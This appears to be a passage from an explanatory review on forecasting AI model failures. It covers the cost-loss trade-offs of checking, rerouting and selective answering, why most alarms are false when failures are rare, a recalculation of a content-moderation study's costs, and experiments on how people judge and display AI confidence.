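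Users with a low cost-loss ratio need forecasts that distinguish between small risks. Richardson notes that increasing a weather ensemble beyond 30 to 50 members barely changes the Brier score but can bring these users large gains. Small samples of an AI model's answers probably limit such users in a similar way, since ten samples can hardly separate a 1% risk from a 3% one.

### Sending the query elsewhere

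Instead of checking an answer, a user can send the query to a stronger model. The choice is then between three expected costs:

- **Rely on the answer:** p × L
- **Check it:** C
- **Reroute the query:** D + q × L

Here D is the extra time the stronger model takes and q is the probability that it fails on that query. If D is 1 minute and q is 4%, rerouting one of the help desk's riskier queries takes 1 + 0.04 × 60 = 3.4 minutes on average, compared with 6.6 for relying on the first answer and 2 for checking it. Checking is therefore best, but if a check took 5 minutes, rerouting would be best.

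The forecast for the stronger model matters as much as the one for the weaker model. A query that both models will probably fail is a poor candidate for rerouting. The probe-guided router for mathematics problems therefore used a separate forecast for each option.

### Answering only some of the queries

Some systems answer only when the forecast risk is low enough and pass the remaining queries to a person, which researchers call selective answering or selective classification. The designer has to trade the share of queries that the system answers against the error rate among those answers. For the help desk, the trade-off looks like this:

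| Share of queries answered | Error rate among the answers |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 5.0% |

The system answers queries from the safer group first, then adds queries from the riskier one. It cannot get the error rate below 1% by answering fewer queries, because it cannot distinguish among the 600 safer ones. This is why PredictaBoard's assessors had to reject almost everything when the limit on errors was strict.

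Setting an error limit is easier than estimating the harm from each mistake, but it can lead to a worse decision. With a 3% limit, the help desk would answer 150 of the riskier queries without checking them. Each unchecked answer would lose 6.6 minutes on average, more than three times as long as a check takes.

### Why most alarms are false when failures are rare

The help desk's forecaster flags 400 answers, of which 44 are wrong, so 89% of the flags are false alarms. A much better forecaster can also raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one has an AUROC of 0.95, and its risk scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If it flags enough answers to catch 80% of the failures, it will also flag about 7% of the right answers. The table shows the results for 10,000 queries.

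| Failure rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 550 | 26% |
| 5% | 400 | 654 | 62% |
| 1% | 80 | 681 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 687 | 99% |

AUROC is 0.95 in every row because it does not depend on how common failures are. Tests with many failures, such as Garg and Beck's test on damaged questions, can therefore give too favourable an impression.

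A forecast can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. With the help desk's costs, checking a flagged answer is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 30 is genuine. That is the case at a 1% failure rate, where about one in nine or ten is genuine, but not at 0.1%, where only about one in 87 is.

### A test in content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to content moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks a rule. The system either accepts the model's decision or sends the item to a human reviewer.

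The model can answer yes or no, or reply that the evidence or the rule is unclear. A simple statistical model then uses the first model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and any "unclear" reply to estimate the probability that the decision is right. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a review (C) from reviewers' time and wages, and the cost of an error (L) from the business lost when customers leave. The ratio C/L was about 0.64.

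On a set of English texts, the predictor's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93 for seven models. For GPT-4o mini it was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single token-probability measure. The predictor escalated 148 of about 900 items, while the cheapest of the simpler methods escalated 331. On short videos in 12 languages, the predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.89 across nine models, and for several of them a single token-probability measure did slightly better.

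Bachar and colleagues report that the predictor cut the cost for GPT-4o mini from $132 with the best simpler method to $38, a fall of 71%. Trusting every decision cost $127. But their formula for cost is unusual:

cost = L × missed errors + (C − L) × caught errors + C × unnecessary reviews

Catching an error already saves L, because it removes one missed error from the first term. The second term subtracts L again, so the formula counts the saving twice.

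The published figures are enough to recalculate the costs. The test contained 135 errors, so an error cost about 94 cents and a review about 60 cents. The 148 reviews alone would cost $89, more than the reported total. The reported $38 implies that the predictor caught about 95 errors and missed 40. Counting each saving once gives a total of $127, with $89 for reviews and $38 for missed errors.

| Subject model | Items escalated | Reported cost | Cost with each saving counted once |
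|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 148 | $38 | $127 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 162 | $41 | $133 |
| GPT-4o | 151 | $51 | $134 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 212 | $45 | $150 |
| Any model, trusting every decision | 0 | $127 | $127 |

By this measure, the predictor saved no money compared with trusting every decision, and it cost more for the other three models in the table. It was still much cheaper than the simpler methods, the best of which would have cost about $229 for GPT-4o mini.

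Escalation failed to save money more because of the cost ratio than because of the predictor. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated items are wrong. For GPT-4o mini, almost exactly 64% were wrong. Bachar and colleagues also tried other ratios, down to 40%. At 40%, the same 148 escalations would bring the total cost to about $94, a saving of about a quarter. The system escalated items with a failure probability above roughly 50%, so a stricter threshold might have saved money even at the 64% ratio.

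Errors made up about 15% of the test items, partly because the researchers removed some correct decisions to balance the data. On a platform with fewer errors, a larger share of escalations would be unnecessary.

### How well people predict failures

Most users have no failure forecast and have to judge from the answer itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. Steyvers calls this difference a "discrimination gap" (UC Irvine, 2025). Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors.

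People also generalise badly from what they have seen a model do. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations after seeing a model get something right or wrong. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

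Teaching people about a model's strengths and weaknesses may help them predict when it will fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, gave 20 people descriptions of what GPT-3.5 did well and badly, and 18 of them became better at predicting its failures. But the participants got worse on some subjects, apparently because they applied a description to questions it did not fit. On moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%. The study had no comparison group that went without the descriptions, and it used the same questions before and after, so practice may explain some of the overall gain.

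An earlier study of the same teaching method found no improvement in the answers people gave with the AI's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone can correctly expect the AI to fail and still not know the answer. In cost-loss terms, a forecast has little value to a person who cannot check the AI's answer.

Human experts can be better than a model at judging which questions it will answer correctly. *SciPredict* (2026) tested models on predicting the results of scientific experiments. It reports that the models were more accurate on questions that experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict, whereas the models' own confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

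Experience with a particular system also helps. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, an agent could answer for its team before anyone saw its answer, and a wrong answer could cost points. Players could mute an agent they distrusted. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving the agents on, and these teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The 79% is measured against never muting, which may not be the best fixed policy, so it is not directly comparable with the help desk's 44%.

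### Does showing the confidence help?

A confidence score can change which answers people accept without improving their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, participants became better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers did not improve.

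*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people who didn't have medical jobs. Each person saw eight medical answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web before deciding.

| Uncertainty shown | Correct decisions | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 67.4% | 55.7% |
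| One score for the answer | 61.7% | 65.7% | No clear change |
| A score for each reasoning step | 64.6% | 66.9% | 31.8% |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | 64.8% | 73.0% | No clear change |

None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for reasoning steps made them check less. The highlighting result differs from some earlier experiments, which *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises. In those, word-level cues reduced overreliance, but they often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

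The medical experiment tested poor forecasts, though. They were based on the model's stated confidence and token probabilities, which are often too high for wrong answers, and the researchers deliberately did not select good ones. Better forecasts might have helped more.

Checks can also miss errors. In the experiment, participants accepted about half of the wrong answers even with no scores to mislead them. If the help desk's checks found only half of the errors, checking the riskier group would bring the total to 2,480 minutes instead of 1,160. Checking everything would bring it to 3,500 minutes, more than if the help desk checked nothing.

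People can also trust an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been about 76% accurate. After seeing its answers, they were right only 49.8% of the time, and explanations did not help. Participants who were more confident in their initial answer were less likely to switch to the AI's.

In another part of the trivia tournaments, teams gave their own answer and then saw suggestions from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%, but the confidence scores contributed little. Teams rarely based decisions on them, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time. One likely reason is that different people had built the agents, so a score of 90% could mean different things from different agents. Agreement could also mislead teams, which failed to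 adopt one agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time when the other agent supported their wrong one.

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can learn to use confidence scores. In the study, 200 people judged whether an AI was right from its confidence alone and were told the result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. Participants did about as well with an underconfident AI. When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants did not learn to reverse the scores.

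So people can correct for a consistent bias, at least in a simple task. But the confidence scores in this experiment separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99), far better than available methods do on real questions. Participants also found out immediately whether each answer was right, which gave them practice that a voter asking about one registration deadline doesn't get.
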